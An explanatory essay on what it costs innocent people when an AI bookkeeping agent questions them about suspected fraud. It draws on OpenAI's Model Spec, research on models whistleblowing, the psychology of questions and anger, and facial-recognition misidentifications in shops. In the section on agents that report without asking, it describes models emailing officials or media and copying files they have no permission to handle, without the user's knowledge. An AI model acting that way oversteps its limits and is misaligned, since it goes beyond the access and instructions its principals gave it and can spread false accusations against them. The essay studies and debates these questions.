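# What it costs innocent people when an AI agent questions them about suspected misconduct

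## Why an AI agent might question the person it works for

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with tools such as email, files or payments, often over many steps. A principal is a person or organisation that the agent acts for and whose instructions it follows. An agent can have several principals. If a company installs an agent in its accounts department, both the company and the employee who gives the agent its work are principals.

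An agent with access to a company's records will sometimes find signs that someone it works for is doing something wrong. It can ask that person about them before it does anything else. If the person is guilty, the question may stop a fraud. But most of the people an agent asks will be innocent, and having to answer harms them in some way.

### The bookkeeping example

Suppose a company has an AI agent to keep its books. The agent matches invoices to the ledger, prepares payments, and takes its daily instructions from the finance manager. Payments above $10,000 need a further approval. While reconciling the accounts, the agent finds five payments of $9,800, totaling $49,000, to a new supplier whose address is the finance manager's home.

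This is roughly what the records would look like if the manager had set up a firm, billed the company for work that was never done and kept each invoice small enough to avoid a second signature. They would also fit an innocent explanation, in which the manager's spouse owns the firm and the board approved the contract in writing. That would explain the address, and the board could have agreed to a fee of $9,800. The agent can open the ledger and the invoices but not the board's papers, so it cannot tell the fraud from the honest contract.

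### What the agent can do

The agent can carry on and pay the next invoice when it arrives. Nobody loses anything if the contract is legitimate, but if it isn't, the company loses another $9,800 with the agent's help.

The agent can look for more evidence, for example by searching the shared files for a contract or checking who added the supplier to the system and when. This doesn't harm the manager as long as the agent keeps to records that its job already covers. Going through the manager's private correspondence would itself be an intrusion. A search can also find nothing for ordinary reasons, such as a board keeping its minutes on paper.

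The agent can raise a concern by telling the manager that the payments look like misconduct and asking about them. It can refuse to process anything more for this supplier. Or it can report the matter to the company's compliance staff, its auditor, the bank or the police.

An agent can combine these responses. It might search first, ask the manager if the search turns up nothing, and hold the sixth payment until the manager replies. For an innocent manager, it matters most whether the agent asks before or after it refuses or reports.

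### Concerns, clarifying questions and permission prompts

Agents ask their principals many questions, and most have nothing to do with misconduct. An agent raises a concern when it tells a principal that something looks like misconduct and asks about it. A clarifying question is about what the principal wants, with no suggestion of wrongdoing. A permission prompt is a request to approve a specific action before the agent takes it.

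| Message | What prompts it | In the bookkeeping example |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | The instruction leaves something open | Should these invoices go under consulting or maintenance? |
| Permission prompt | The action is of a kind that needs approval | Approve a payment of $9,800 to this supplier? |
| Concern | The facts look like misconduct | Five payments just under the limit went to your home address. Is there an approval on file? |

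An agent sends a permission prompt because of the type of action. If it must get approval for every payment, it asks an honest manager and a dishonest one in the same words, so the prompt gives no information about either. The agent raises a concern because of something specific about the manager and the payments. A single message can combine two of these types, as when the agent asks for approval of the sixth payment and mentions the address. That message is still a concern, because it suggests misconduct.

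### Why asking first is attractive

The main argument for asking is that the agent has only some of the relevant information. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an essay on its published rules for its models, OpenAI writes that models can rely only on what is observable in the current interaction, and that they rarely know a user's full situation or intent, or what safeguards exist outside the model. The finance manager's company may have plenty of such safeguards, and perhaps an auditor looked at this supplier last month. If asked, the manager can point to the board's approval in one line, and then the agent, or a colleague with access to the board's papers, can check it.

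The other argument is that a mistaken question does less damage than a mistaken report or refusal. Suppose the contract is honest but the agent reports the manager to the bank. People outside the company now have an allegation of fraud against the manager and, by implication, the manager's spouse. The agent cannot take the email back, and the manager may hear of it only when somebody calls. A mistaken refusal is milder, but the supplier goes unpaid under a valid contract and the manager has to find out why. If the agent questions the manager instead, only one person hears the suspicion, and that person can correct it immediately.

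Questioning a guilty manager warns them that they are suspected, and they can then lie, forge an approval, delete the invoices or take away the agent's access. Asking for a document that somebody else can verify makes lying harder, but it still warns the manager. How much this matters depends on how much harm a delay could do. The agent can hold a sixth payment of $9,800 while it waits, so the company risks little by letting the manager answer first. The case for asking would be much weaker if the records suggested that someone's life was in danger.

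### Agents that report without asking

Some AI models report on their own initiative, and researchers have begun to test for it. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the work of Agrawal and colleagues (2025), who define whistleblowing by a language model as "model-initiated attempts to transmit information beyond the immediate conversation boundary" without the user's instruction or confirmation. Agrawal and colleagues count an attempt when the agent drafts and sends an email to a government official, a media contact or an internal authority, or when it saves incriminating correspondence somewhere it has no permission to, without the user's approval or knowledge. They built a dataset called WhistleBench to measure how likely a model is to do these things, and tested a selection of chatbots on it. Slavkovik and colleagues treat it as established that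 AI agents can whistleblow.

Agrawal and colleagues define whistleblowing more broadly than is usual for people. Slavkovik and colleagues take their definition from the whistleblowing scholar Jubb, who requires the disclosure to reach an outside body that could correct the wrong. If the bookkeeping agent wrote to the company's own compliance office without telling the manager, that would be whistleblowing under Agrawal and colleagues' definition but not under Jubb's. Raising a concern with the manager is not whistleblowing under either definition, because the concern stays within the conversation.

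An agent that can send such an email may still have poor grounds for sending it. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that AI agents should be able to whistleblow, but they attach many procedural conditions. In their scheme, the agent reports through an authorised channel, starting with internal compliance, and may go straight to an independent auditor or a regulator only in urgent cases. Someone then screens the report, checking among other things that the allegation is coherent and that no reliable evidence contradicts it.

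The bookkeeping example shows a gap in that test. The board's written approval would contradict an allegation of fraud, but the agent has never had it, so a false allegation could pass. Asking the manager is probably the easiest way to get the approval into the file before anyone else reads the accusation.

Slavkovik and colleagues also limit protected whistleblowing to reports about the organisation that makes or deploys the agent. They treat disclosures about the user as a matter of confidentiality, like a doctor's duty to a patient, which requires silence by default but allows exceptions. They set this limit partly to avoid what they call "random snitching". The finance manager is the agent's user, so even writers who favour whistleblowing machines would not give the agent a general licence to report the manager. Slavkovik and colleagues add that the law has not yet settled who is liable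 when a machine's report is wrongful.

### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The version of 27 October 2025 ranks instructions by authority (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's fixed "root" rules rank highest, followed by its other rules, then instructions from developers, who build applications on the models, and then instructions from users. Neither developers nor users can override a root rule.

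Under one root rule, the model may not adopt goals beyond those its instructions entail. OpenAI lists "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality" among the forbidden goals and gives whistleblowing and vigilantism as examples. A bookkeeping agent that followed this rule would not write to the police about the five payments on its own initiative. OpenAI itself, however, monitors use of its models automatically and, after human review, may refer a case to law enforcement if it involves an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety. Some odd invoices would be unlikely to meet that standard.

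OpenAI defends the general approach in its 2026 essay. It argues that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would end up deciding moral questions on a very broad scale. The objection is that an agent that never reports will sometimes stay silent about a real crime. OpenAI accepts that some people will disagree with the outcome in particular cases, and it puts human autonomy first.

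Another root rule is that the model should assume good intent. It should generally assume that users have the goals of an average, reasonable person, and skip needless clarifying questions. If a request has both an acceptable and an unacceptable reading, the model should assume the acceptable one and not judge the user. An instruction to pay a supplier is routine, so an agent following only this rule might pay without asking questions.

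But OpenAI also wants the model to "err on the side of asking the user for confirmation or clarification" before it takes an action that could have bad consequences. It should do this when the instruction may not fit what the user otherwise seems to want, when the user may have made a mistake, or when the source of the instruction may be unclear, for example because someone has pasted in text from a web page that an attacker altered.

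The sixth invoice may not fit any of these, since the manager may want exactly what the instruction states. The approval limit gives the agent a better reason to ask. OpenAI treats an instruction as misaligned if it conflicts with the letter or the implied intent of an instruction from a higher authority. If the company set the limit when it configured the agent, five payments of $9,800 comply with the letter of that limit but may well defeat its purpose. The agent can then ask about the conflict between the company's instruction and the manager's without assuming anything about the manager's character.

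How the agent asks also matters. OpenAI wants the model to generally comply when a user's intent is unclear and no other rule prohibits the request, and never to ask about the user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. An agent that asked the manager "Are you stealing from the company?" and then paid or refused based on the answer would break this rule. An agent that pointed out the limit and asked where to find the approval would be closer to confirming a costly action. The difference is small, because the answer to that question also determines whether the agent makes the payment.

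OpenAI has since revised its Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dated 29 October 2026, announced a version organised around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice, with the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged.

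Two of the changes Mowshowitz describes are relevant to the finance manager. OpenAI moved the rule on controlling side effects (the unintended or irreversible results of an agent's actions) from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. That seems poorly suited to cases where the user is misbehaving. Mowshowitz regrets the move but passes on an AI model's opinion that it changes nothing in practice. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI also expanded its guidance on side effects, so the move does not mean that the company has lost interest in the subject.

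The other change, Mowshowitz reports, is that the model should now check with people when it expects that they might not endorse their own request on reflection. It may raise consequences they have overlooked, but it should leave the decision to them. This gives the model a reason to ask even if the person has done nothing wrong. An honest finance manager, for example, might be glad to hear how five payments of $9,800 to a home address would look to an auditor.

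These are OpenAI's aims. The company acknowledged with both versions of the Spec that its models do not yet fully follow it, so an agent may ask when it should not, or report when it should have asked.

Even an agent that does everything right will sometimes message an honest finance manager about suspicious payments to the manager's own address. Such messages can imply an accusation, damage trust, take up time and, if they come often, cause alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to warnings after receiving many that are mostly needless.

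## When a question amounts to an accusation

An innocent person can hear an accusation in a question that accuses them of nothing. The argument that this costs them something runs as follows:

1. A question about someone's conduct presupposes that the conduct needs explaining.
2. The person who hears the question infers that the questioner thinks wrongdoing is possible.
3. It is bad for a person that someone thinks them a possible wrongdoer, even if nothing else comes of it.

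If all of this is true, an honest finance manager loses something as soon as the agent's message arrives, even if a one-line reply settles the matter. I think that is roughly right, but the argument overstates what questions presuppose, and most of the evidence on what people infer from them comes from onlookers rather than the people being questioned.

### What a question takes for granted

A presupposition is something a speaker takes for granted instead of stating. Lecture slides from UC San Diego illustrate this with the verbs "blame" and "criticise". Someone who says people blamed Ralph for something presupposes that it was bad and asserts that Ralph did it. Someone who says they criticised Ralph for it presupposes that he did it and asserts that it was bad. A presupposition survives negation, so "he didn't regret going to the concert" still implies that he went. Denying the presupposition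 creates a contradiction, as in saying that he regretted going to the concert but did not go.

Suppose the bookkeeping agent asks, "Why did you pay this supplier $9,800 five times?" The question presupposes that the manager made the payments, so the agent would contradict itself if it added that the manager had made none. The question also suggests that the payments need explaining, but it does not strictly presuppose this. The agent could take back the suggestion without contradiction by adding that the payments are not odd and that it only needs a description for the ledger. "Is there an approval on file?" presupposes even less, because it leaves open whether an approval exists.

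The suggestion of wrongdoing can still be obvious. In *Soliciting Accounts With Why-Interrogatives in Conversation*, Bolden and Robinson (2011) used conversation analysis, the close study of how people talk to each other, to examine questions such as "Why did you do that?" They call these questions "Janus-faced" because the person asking admits to not knowing something that the other person may be able to explain, but also claims to know something about the event and challenges whether it was justified. If the person answering was responsible for the event, the question is often critical of them. English and Russian speakers seem to know this, because they systematically hold back such questions when asking would be critical. An agent that asks "why" as soon as it notices something odd is asking a question that people tend to hold back.

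False presuppositions do a different kind of damage, because people may remember them as facts. In four experiments reported in *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (Loftus, 1975), 490 subjects watched films of events such as car accidents and classroom disruptions, then answered questions about them. If a question presupposed an object that had not been in the scene, subjects were more likely to report later that they had seen it. The bookkeeping agent could make this mistake by asking a colleague, "When did the manager split the contract into five payments?" The ledger shows five payments but doesn't show that anyone split the contract, and the colleague might later remember that the manager did.

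### What listeners infer from a question

Even a question with no false presupposition can make listeners think that the questioner knows something. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, explain this with the philosopher Paul Grice's rule of conversation that people should say only what they have evidence for. Listeners who assume that a questioner is following the rule will treat the question itself as evidence.

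To test this, the researchers recorded interviews between women students. The interviewer asked one set of questions that probed for extroversion, such as what the respondent would do to liven up a party, and another for introversion, such as when she had felt left out of a group. Then 155 male undergraduates rated how extroverted a respondent was on a scale from 1 to 7. Some heard only the questions, some only the answers, some both, and a control group heard neither.

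The controls gave the respondent an average rating of 4.40. Students who heard only the questions rated her 4.98 if the questions were about extroversion and 3.77 if they were about introversion. They could tell that the questions were biased, but the more biased they thought the questions were, the more extreme their judgements of her, apparently because they assumed that the interviewer must have had a reason to ask.

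A second experiment, with 198 male undergraduates, tested that explanation. The researchers told half of them that the interviewer had never met the respondent and had drawn her questions at random from a fishbowl. The other half heard nothing about where the questions came from.

| What the students heard | Rating after introvert questions | Rating after extrovert questions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only, origin not stated | 3.74 | 5.05 |
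| Questions only, from a fishbowl | 4.12 | 4.10 |
| Questions and answers, origin not stated | 3.95 | 5.17 |
| Questions and answers, from a fishbowl | 3.81 | 4.76 |

The fishbowl removed the questions' effect on students who heard only the questions. It did not help when students could hear the answers, even though leading questions had prompted those answers.

Swann and colleagues studied questions about extroversion, not misconduct, and they expected people to reject questions that imply something rare, such as cannibalism. But Wegner, Wenzlaff, Kerker and Beattie (1981) found a similar effect for accusations in their research on innuendo in the media. According to Swann and colleagues' summary, observers tended to infer guilt both from an incriminating question, such as "Did Maxwell strike his teacher?", and from a denial that he had. Kapferer, writing about how to deny rumours, reports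 that innuendo was less persuasive than direct incrimination in such research but still left a negative impression.

It is less clear how much the source matters. Swann and colleagues think people ignore conjectures from anyone they consider irrational or ill-informed, and give the example of adults who dismiss what children say. Kapferer reports that innuendo had an effect even when its source had little credibility. If Kapferer is right, a colleague who thinks the bookkeeping agent is often wrong may still think a little worse of the manager after reading its question.

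All of these experiments measured what onlookers thought. Unlike the onlookers, the manager already knows whether the payments were honest, but can still reason as they did and conclude that the agent has found something and suspects them. That seems very likely, though the experiments didn't measure it.

### Whether suspicion is bad in itself

Suppose the manager learns that the agent suspected them, but nobody investigates and nobody else finds out. Some philosophers think the manager could still have a complaint.

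*Doxastic Wronging* (Basu and Schroeder, 2018) describes a person who has struggled with alcohol for years but has been sober for eight months. They drink nothing at a reception, but a guest spills wine on their sleeve. At home, their spouse smells the wine and believes they have been drinking. The spouse has some evidence and has done nothing unkind, but the belief still hurts. Basu and Schroeder call this a doxastic wronging, in which one person wrongs another by what she believes about him, not just through the effects of that belief.

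Their argument depends on what would count as a good apology. The spouse could apologise for not investigating first, or for letting the suspicion show. Neither apology would be enough if the spouse still believed that the person had been drinking, so the belief itself seems to need an apology. Marušić and White (2018), in *How Can Beliefs Wrong?*, agree that people often feel wronged by what others think of them, but explain why this is puzzling. Whether a belief would hurt someone has no bearing on whether it is true, so the hurt looks like the wrong kind of reason to give up the belief.

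Basu and Schroeder respond that morality affects how much evidence a belief needs. On this view, called moral encroachment, a smell of wine might justify a trivial belief but not one that matters so much to a marriage. In *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, Basu (2020) separates this claim about justification from the claim that beliefs can wrong people. She bases the second claim on the idea that beliefs partly make up our relationships.

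Enoch and Spectre, in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, reject the idea that beliefs wrong people. They imagine that the spouse's confidence that the person has been drinking rises from 10% to 80%, but stops short of belief. The person would have much the same complaint. But the smell of wine is evidence, and it is hard to see why it should not make the spouse more confident. Moral encroachment explains why the spouse should hold back from a firm belief, but not why they should ignore evidence when judging how likely it is that the person has been drinking.

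Enoch and Spectre argue against the idea that the spouse has a moral duty to believe the best whatever the evidence shows. They say it is close to incoherent to think, "The evidence shows that you drank, but I believe that you didn't." Most people don't want to be believed in that way either. Innocent people want others to look hard at the evidence and conclude that they are innocent. Enoch and Spectre compare this to wanting someone to find you attractive. A person who doesn't can hurt you a great deal but hasn't wronged you.

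*Belief, blame, and inquiry* (2023) defends doxastic wronging against this objection. It argues that forming a belief closes an inquiry, while becoming more or less confident does not, and that this helps explain why only beliefs can wrong people.

The disagreement matters less when an agent asks a sincere question. The agent has not closed its inquiry, so defenders of doxastic wronging have little reason to say that it has wronged the manager. Enoch and Spectre think that people may owe it to each other to hear an explanation before forming a belief, and an agent that asks is doing that. But their example shows that suspicion can hurt well before it becomes belief. So the third premise is plausible if it means that suspicion harms an innocent person, but much more doubtful if it means that suspicion wrongs them. How much suspicion hurts depends on the relationship, and a spouse's may well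 hurt more than a machine's.

### Who may ask for an answer

People accept questions from an auditor that they would resent from a neighbour. Duff (2018), in *Responsibility and Reciprocity*, explains this by separating answerability, or having to account for something, from liability to blame or punishment. People are answerable for particular things to particular others, who need the standing to call them to account. Duff also asks what the questioner owes in return. One requirement is being open to persuasion, which means at least having some idea of what answer would clear the person.

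The bookkeeping agent can probably meet both conditions. The company set the approval limit, the manager is accountable to the company for following it, and the agent works for the company as well as the manager. The agent therefore has grounds to ask about the limit, but not about the manager's marriage or the spouse's other income. By asking for an approval, it also tells the manager what would settle the matter.

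Duff thinks that a presumption of innocence also applies outside the courtroom. In *Who Must Presume Whom to Be Innocent of What?* (2013), he bases it on the civic trust that he thinks the state and other citizens owe every citizen. Suspicion can qualify this presumption without defeating it. His critics prefer to keep the presumption within the criminal process. In *Presumptions Broad and Narrow* (2013), he grants that their arguments are strong but maintains that moral presumptions of innocence also exist in other settings. For the agent, this could mean asking about the five payments while continuing to treat the manager as honest in everything else.

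### How people read anger and silence

An innocent person who feels accused may get angry, and other people may then take the anger as a sign of guilt. *Anger Damns the Innocent* (DeCelles, Adams and colleagues, 2021) reports six studies of these two effects. The first four tested how people judge anger, with 4,983 online participants and 136 professionals.

In the first study, almost 2,000 people watched clips from *Judge Faith*, a television show in which a real judge hears disputes. They rated how angry each defendant was and how likely they were to be guilty. The angrier a defendant seemed, the more likely viewers were to think the defendant was guilty, even after the researchers accounted for the type of offence and the defendants' demographics. This is a correlation, so the guilty defendants might really have been angrier.

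The second study removed that problem by keeping the case the same and varying the reaction. Participants read about a man on trial for armed robbery who stayed silent, denied the charge calmly, or said he was irritated or outraged. They thought him guiltier when he was irritated than when he was calm, guiltier still when he was outraged, and guiltiest when he stayed silent. In their account for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the researchers explain that the man seemed less trustworthy and less authentic when he was angry than when he was calm.

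The third study used two stories set outside the courtroom, which Hawkins describes in *Anger*. In one, a man called Nathan is suspected of taking money from the tills at work, and in the other he is suspected of cheating on his partner. He denies it either by yelling or by calmly saying that he can't believe anyone would think this of him. In both stories, participants thought Nathan was guiltier when he yelled.

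For the fourth study, the researchers recruited people who judge guilt as part of their work, including fraud investigators, auditors, police officers and lawyers. These professionals read about computers that had disappeared from an area only three employees could enter. One employee responded calmly, one responded angrily and one stayed silent. The professionals thought the angry and silent employees were about equally guilty, and both guiltier than the calm one. According to the Rotman School of Management, many of them justified this with Shakespeare's line about protesting too much.

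The last two studies tested whether anger is a sign of guilt. In the fifth, 401 online participants recalled being accused of something. Those who recalled a false accusation said they had been angrier than those who recalled a true one, whether the matter was serious or trivial. But such memories are unreliable, and people have an obvious motive to remember themselves as innocent.

In the sixth study, the researchers made real accusations. They gave 230 university students either an easy task, capitalising the first and last letters of paragraphs, or a hard one, finding and deleting all the adverbs. They then accused every student of failing to follow the instructions and said they might withhold a $2 bonus. Of the students with the easy task, 82% had done it correctly, so the accusation against them was false. Over 99% of those with the hard task had made mistakes. The falsely accused students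 were angrier than the rightly accused ones.

This is good evidence that false accusations make people angry, but the students with the easy task were probably also more certain that they were right. The researchers say their argument depends on people seeing themselves as innocent. The finance manager meets that condition, because they know the board approved the contract.

Young (2021) points out in *We think anger is a sign of guilt* that the angry denials in the early studies were far angrier than anything participants reported feeling when someone falsely accused them, so an extreme outburst might still be a sign of guilt. But people also judged a man more harshly when he was merely irritated, and an honest manager could easily sound irritated in a reply to the agent.

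Avoiding the question doesn't help either. *Answers and Evasions* (Clayman, 2001), a study of how politicians resist journalists' questions, argues that an audience that notices an evasion will look for the reason behind it. When George W. Bush gave unforthcoming answers about cocaine early in his first presidential campaign, his evasiveness itself became a news story. The finance manager may have an ordinary reason for not replying, such as being on holiday.

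### Questioners who expect guilt

Suspicion also affects what the questioner does next. Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky (2003), in *Behavioral Confirmation in the Interrogation Room*, paired 104 psychology students as interrogators and suspects. Half the suspects were guilty of a mock theft and half were innocent. Separately, the researchers led half the interrogators to believe that most suspects were guilty, and the other half that most were innocent. In effect, this changed the interrogators' beliefs about the base rate, the share of cases that involve real misconduct.

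Interrogators who expected guilt chose more questions that presumed it, used more interrogation techniques and pressed harder for a confession. The researchers then played recordings to 78 other students, who heard the interrogator, the suspect or both. These listeners tended to judge a suspect guilty if the interrogator had presumed guilt. They did not allow enough for how the questioning had affected the suspect's behaviour.

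There were only 13 pairs in each combination of expectation and guilt, and nobody's job was at risk. An agent that sends one polite message also applies much less pressure than an interrogator who wants a confession. But the result fits other evidence that people cooperate with biased questions. Swann and colleagues reanalysed 40 interviews from an earlier study and found that respondents had accepted the premises of leading questions 97% of the time, whether or not they had the trait in question. If the agent asked the manager to describe a time when they had been careless about approvals, an honest manager would probably come up with one.

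A question can therefore create evidence against an innocent person. Suppose the manager replies, "I can't believe you're asking me this. The board dealt with it in March." The reply is true, but it sounds irritated and has no document attached. The agent might then ask a sharper question and get a shorter answer. An auditor who later reads the exchange sees a manager being defensive about payments to their own address. The ledger contained no evidence of defensiveness, and the exchange would not have happened if the agent had found the board's approval itself.

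Even so, DeCelles advises people to spend more time asking questions and seeking information and less time making accusations. In the University of Virginia's *New Research Finds Angry Denials of Wrongdoing Leave Strong Impressions of Guilt*, her co-author Adams suggests wondering whether a person is innocent instead of whether they are guilty. For the bookkeeping agent, that would mean looking for the approval as hard as it looks for other suspicious payments.

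### Four hard cases

Airport staff ask passengers whether they packed their own bags. If they ask everyone, they imply nothing about any particular passenger, just as the questions drawn from the fishbowl implied nothing about the respondent. But passengers have to know that everyone gets the question. When Swann and colleagues didn't say where the questions came from, only 29 of 99 students assumed that the interviewer had drawn them at random. Students who knew about the fishbowl read nothing into the questions but still drew conclusions from the answers, so a passenger who answers angrily may still attract suspicion. An agent could do the same as the airport staff by asking for the approval behind every payment to a new supplier. That would make the question less insulting, but it would also interrupt far more people.

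A question from a friend is harder to judge. Friends have more reason than strangers to think well of each other, so a friend's doubts can hurt more. But a friend who suspects you and says nothing gives you no chance to explain. A second question may hurt most. You might expect a friend to take your word, and Enoch and Spectre allow that someone close to you may owe it to you to stop looking for evidence once you have denied something. Nobody expects this of an auditor, who has to see the document even if your answer is convincing. The agent's job is closer to the auditor's, so the manager can more easily accept a request for proof.

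Some questions have an obvious innocent answer. If the agent asks why a payment went out on a Sunday and the manager explains that the bank runs scheduled payments at weekends, the question has probably done no harm, because few people would see it as an accusation. But an obvious answer can make a serious question more insulting. If the agent asks whether the manager had permission to receive their own monthly salary, the manager may wonder why it considered theft before the ordinary explanation. A lot also depends on what the manager thinks the agent knows. If the manager assumes that it can read the board's papers, a question about the five payments looks like a refusal to believe them, but if the manager knows that it can't, the question looks like a reasonable request for a missing document.

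The bookkeeping agent's actual message was, "Five payments just under the limit went to your home address. Is there an approval on file?" Everything it states is true, and its question presupposes nothing false. The accusation comes from the facts the agent chose to combine. "Just under the limit" suggests someone avoiding a second signature, and "your home address" identifies who would have benefited. Most managers would correctly infer that the agent thought fraud was possible. An honest manager can clear this up by sending the approval, but if the agent copies the message to a colleague, the colleague may remember the suspicion and never see the reply.

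## How false suspicion harms shoppers and people stopped by police

Much of the evidence about false suspicion, meaning suspicion of innocent people, comes from shops and police stops. Shop staff and police officers confront strangers every day, many of them innocent. Most of these encounters are harsher than a message about five payments. They show how bad false suspicion can get, and they help separate the harm of being suspected from the harm of what people do about the suspicion.

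### Two shoppers and a watchlist

Some British shops use a facial recognition service called Facewatch. When staff believe someone has stolen, they can add that person's picture to a watchlist, with a report of what happened. The service compares the face of everyone who comes in with the pictures on the list and alerts staff if it finds a match. Retailers share entries, so a report from one shop can lead to an alert in another.

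On 27 January 2026, staff at a Sainsbury's in south London told Warren Rajah, a 42-year-old data strategist who shopped there locally, to leave and took away his purchases. When he asked why, they reportedly pointed to a sign about facial recognition. The Independent's *Sainsbury’s shopper felt like a ‘criminal’ after facial recognition error* reports that staff had approached him instead of another person in the store who was on the watchlist.

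Rajah had to send Facewatch a copy of his passport and a photograph of himself to find out whether he was on the list. Facewatch then told him it had no record of him. Sainsbury's apologised and offered him a £75 voucher. Rajah told the Press Association that "you feel like a criminal and you don't even understand why", and that he had no interest in shopping at Sainsbury's again.

Byron Long, 66, had a worse experience at a B&M discount store in Cardiff. Shipton (2026), in *Information Commissioner probes facial recognition case where shopper was wrongly accused*, reports that an employee stopped Long on 29 April 2025 and told him in front of other customers that he was a thief and had to leave. The shop believed he had stolen goods worth £75 on 9 April, when in fact he had bought cat treats for £7 on that visit.

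Long eventually got the CCTV footage, which showed him paying. B&M apologised, told him Facewatch no longer held his data, and offered him a £25 voucher, which he rejected as an insult. Facewatch suspended the user who had submitted the false report. Long said the incident had badly affected his already fragile mental health and that he was now very anxious whenever he went shopping. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, has since asked both companies for information.

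Staff applied a warning about someone else to Rajah. They identified Long correctly, but the report about him was false. Sainsbury's states on its website that the system has a "99.98 per cent accuracy rate", but a measure of how well software matches faces would cover neither mistake. Sainsbury's and Facewatch both blamed human error for Rajah's removal. That may be a fair explanation, but it doesn't reduce the harm to Rajah, who had his shopping taken away.

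Nobody knows how often this happens. Retail Systems' *Retailers’ AI facial recognition technology ‘falsely accusing’ shoppers of theft*, which summarises a Guardian investigation, reports that Facewatch sent more than 50,000 alerts in a single month. Even if 99.98% of alerts identified the right person, about ten a month would identify the wrong one, and shops would add their own mistakes to those. Big Brother Watch's *Innocent people are being wrongly placed on facial recognition watchlists* (2026) mentions 21 innocent people who had been in touch with the group over the previous year. The group campaigns against the technology, so it has a reason to look for such people. But most wrongly identified shoppers probably never contact a campaign group, so the true number is likely higher.

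Sainsbury's staff wrongly suspected another shopper on 6 August 2026. According to Asian Trader, two managers at the East Dulwich store asked Matt Arnold to leave while he was at a self-service checkout. He had scanned his shopping and his loyalty card and was waiting for someone to authorise an alcohol purchase. Few shoplifters would do that, and the managers could have taken it as a reason to check again. Sainsbury's apologised for another human error and temporarily stopped using Facewatch at the store.

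The effects can last much longer than the encounter. TechRadar's *‘Shaking from head to toe’* quotes a man who "was scared to go into a shop" after staff at Home Bargains ordered him out while he was buying vitamins. Accounts like his come from people upset enough to talk to a journalist, so they show how serious the harm can be but not how serious it usually is. Some people shrug off a mistaken challenge. One reader who commented on Shipton's article had set off a door alarm, held up a receipt and exchanged smiles with people nearby. Another reader replied that this was nothing like having your face in a database of thieves.

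### The New Zealand trial

A trial in New Zealand gives better figures. Foodstuffs North Island used facial recognition in 25 of its supermarkets from 8 February to 7 September 2024, while the country's privacy regulator monitored the trial. The numbers of scans and alerts below come from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025). The counts of people staff wrongly approached come from the evaluation firm Scarlatti, as reported in Foodstuffs' *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use*.

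| Stage of the trial | Number |
|---|---|
| Faces scanned, including repeat visits | 225,972,004 |
| Alerts | 1,742 |
| Confirmed matches | 1,208 |
| Alerts without a confirmed match | 534 |
| People approached who were the wrong person | 9 |
| Wrong people asked to leave | 2 |

The system produced only about one alert for every 130,000 scans, but 31% of those alerts had no confirmed match. The trial's rules required at least two authorised staff to check a match before anyone approached the customer. If the records are right, that check is probably the main reason hundreds of doubtful alerts led to only nine known mistakes. Scarlatti attributed all nine to failures in the human process.

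The records may not be right. In *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, Sagen reviews the full inquiry report and finds 117 cases in which the checks may have failed. Up to 13 were known failures. In another 70, the store's notes did not make clear whether the person was a match or whether staff had approached them. In 31 more, staff had approached someone but had not recorded whether it was the right person. The notes on the last three were unclear in other ways. Sagen's 117 is an upper limit, since unclear notes do not mean that staff got the wrong person, but it suggests that nine is a minimum.

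Sagen also quotes the evaluator's view that facial recognition most likely made false approaches more common because staff approached more people. If a shop challenges twice as many people and makes the same proportion of mistakes, it will challenge twice as many innocent people.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner concluded that the trial was lawful. It considered the intrusion on customers' privacy high but thought the safeguards reduced it to an acceptable level, and it found that the system had helped reduce serious violence. Scarlatti's best estimate was that harmful incidents fell by 16%. Sagen doubts the comparison behind such estimates because the stores without facial recognition stopped reporting regularly. If the 16% is roughly right, though, the trial spared some shop workers an assault or a threat but humiliated a small number of customers.

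The Commissioner warned that developers had trained the technology overseas, without enough data on New Zealanders, and that it might be less accurate for Māori and Pacific people. According to Biometric Update, the consumer group Consumer NZ complained that the trial did not record the ethnicity of the people it misidentified. Without that record, nobody can check whether the mistakes fell more heavily on one group.

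### What happened at Rite Aid

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition from 2012 to 2020 with far fewer safeguards. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sued the company over this. The details below are allegations from the FTC's complaint (2023). Rite Aid disagreed with the allegations but was glad to settle, according to Claims Journal's *Rite Aid Banned from Facial Recognition Tech Use For 5 Years* (2023).

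Rite Aid built a database of at least tens of thousands of people it suspected of crimes or other trouble, and told its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". Many of the pictures were blurry or badly lit. For most entries, the alert sent to employees included instructions to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused. The alert generally did not include the software's confidence score for the match.

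Some of the matches were implausible. After a Rite Aid store in the Bronx added one picture to the database in May 2020, the system produced more than 1,000 alerts for it by July, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded outcomes for fewer than 3% of those alerts and marked all of those matches as bad, but Rite Aid left the picture in the database. In another case, employees called the police on a Black woman and asked her to leave because the system had matched her with someone they described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

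The employees often went further than the alert required. When it called only for watching a customer or offering help, they recorded asking the customer to leave more often than they recorded watching them. They also searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. Her mother told the company that she had missed work because the girl was so distraught. Other customers complained that staff had accused them in front of their children, colleagues or employers.

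The FTC argued that Rite Aid's use of facial recognition burdened some racial groups more than others. White people were the largest group in the areas around about 80% of Rite Aid's stores, but around only about 40% of the stores with facial recognition. Alerts in mostly Black or Asian areas were also more likely to have low confidence scores, which meant they were more likely to be wrong. One man wrote to the company that the experience had changed how he felt whenever he walked into a store, and that Black men should not have to feel like thieves.

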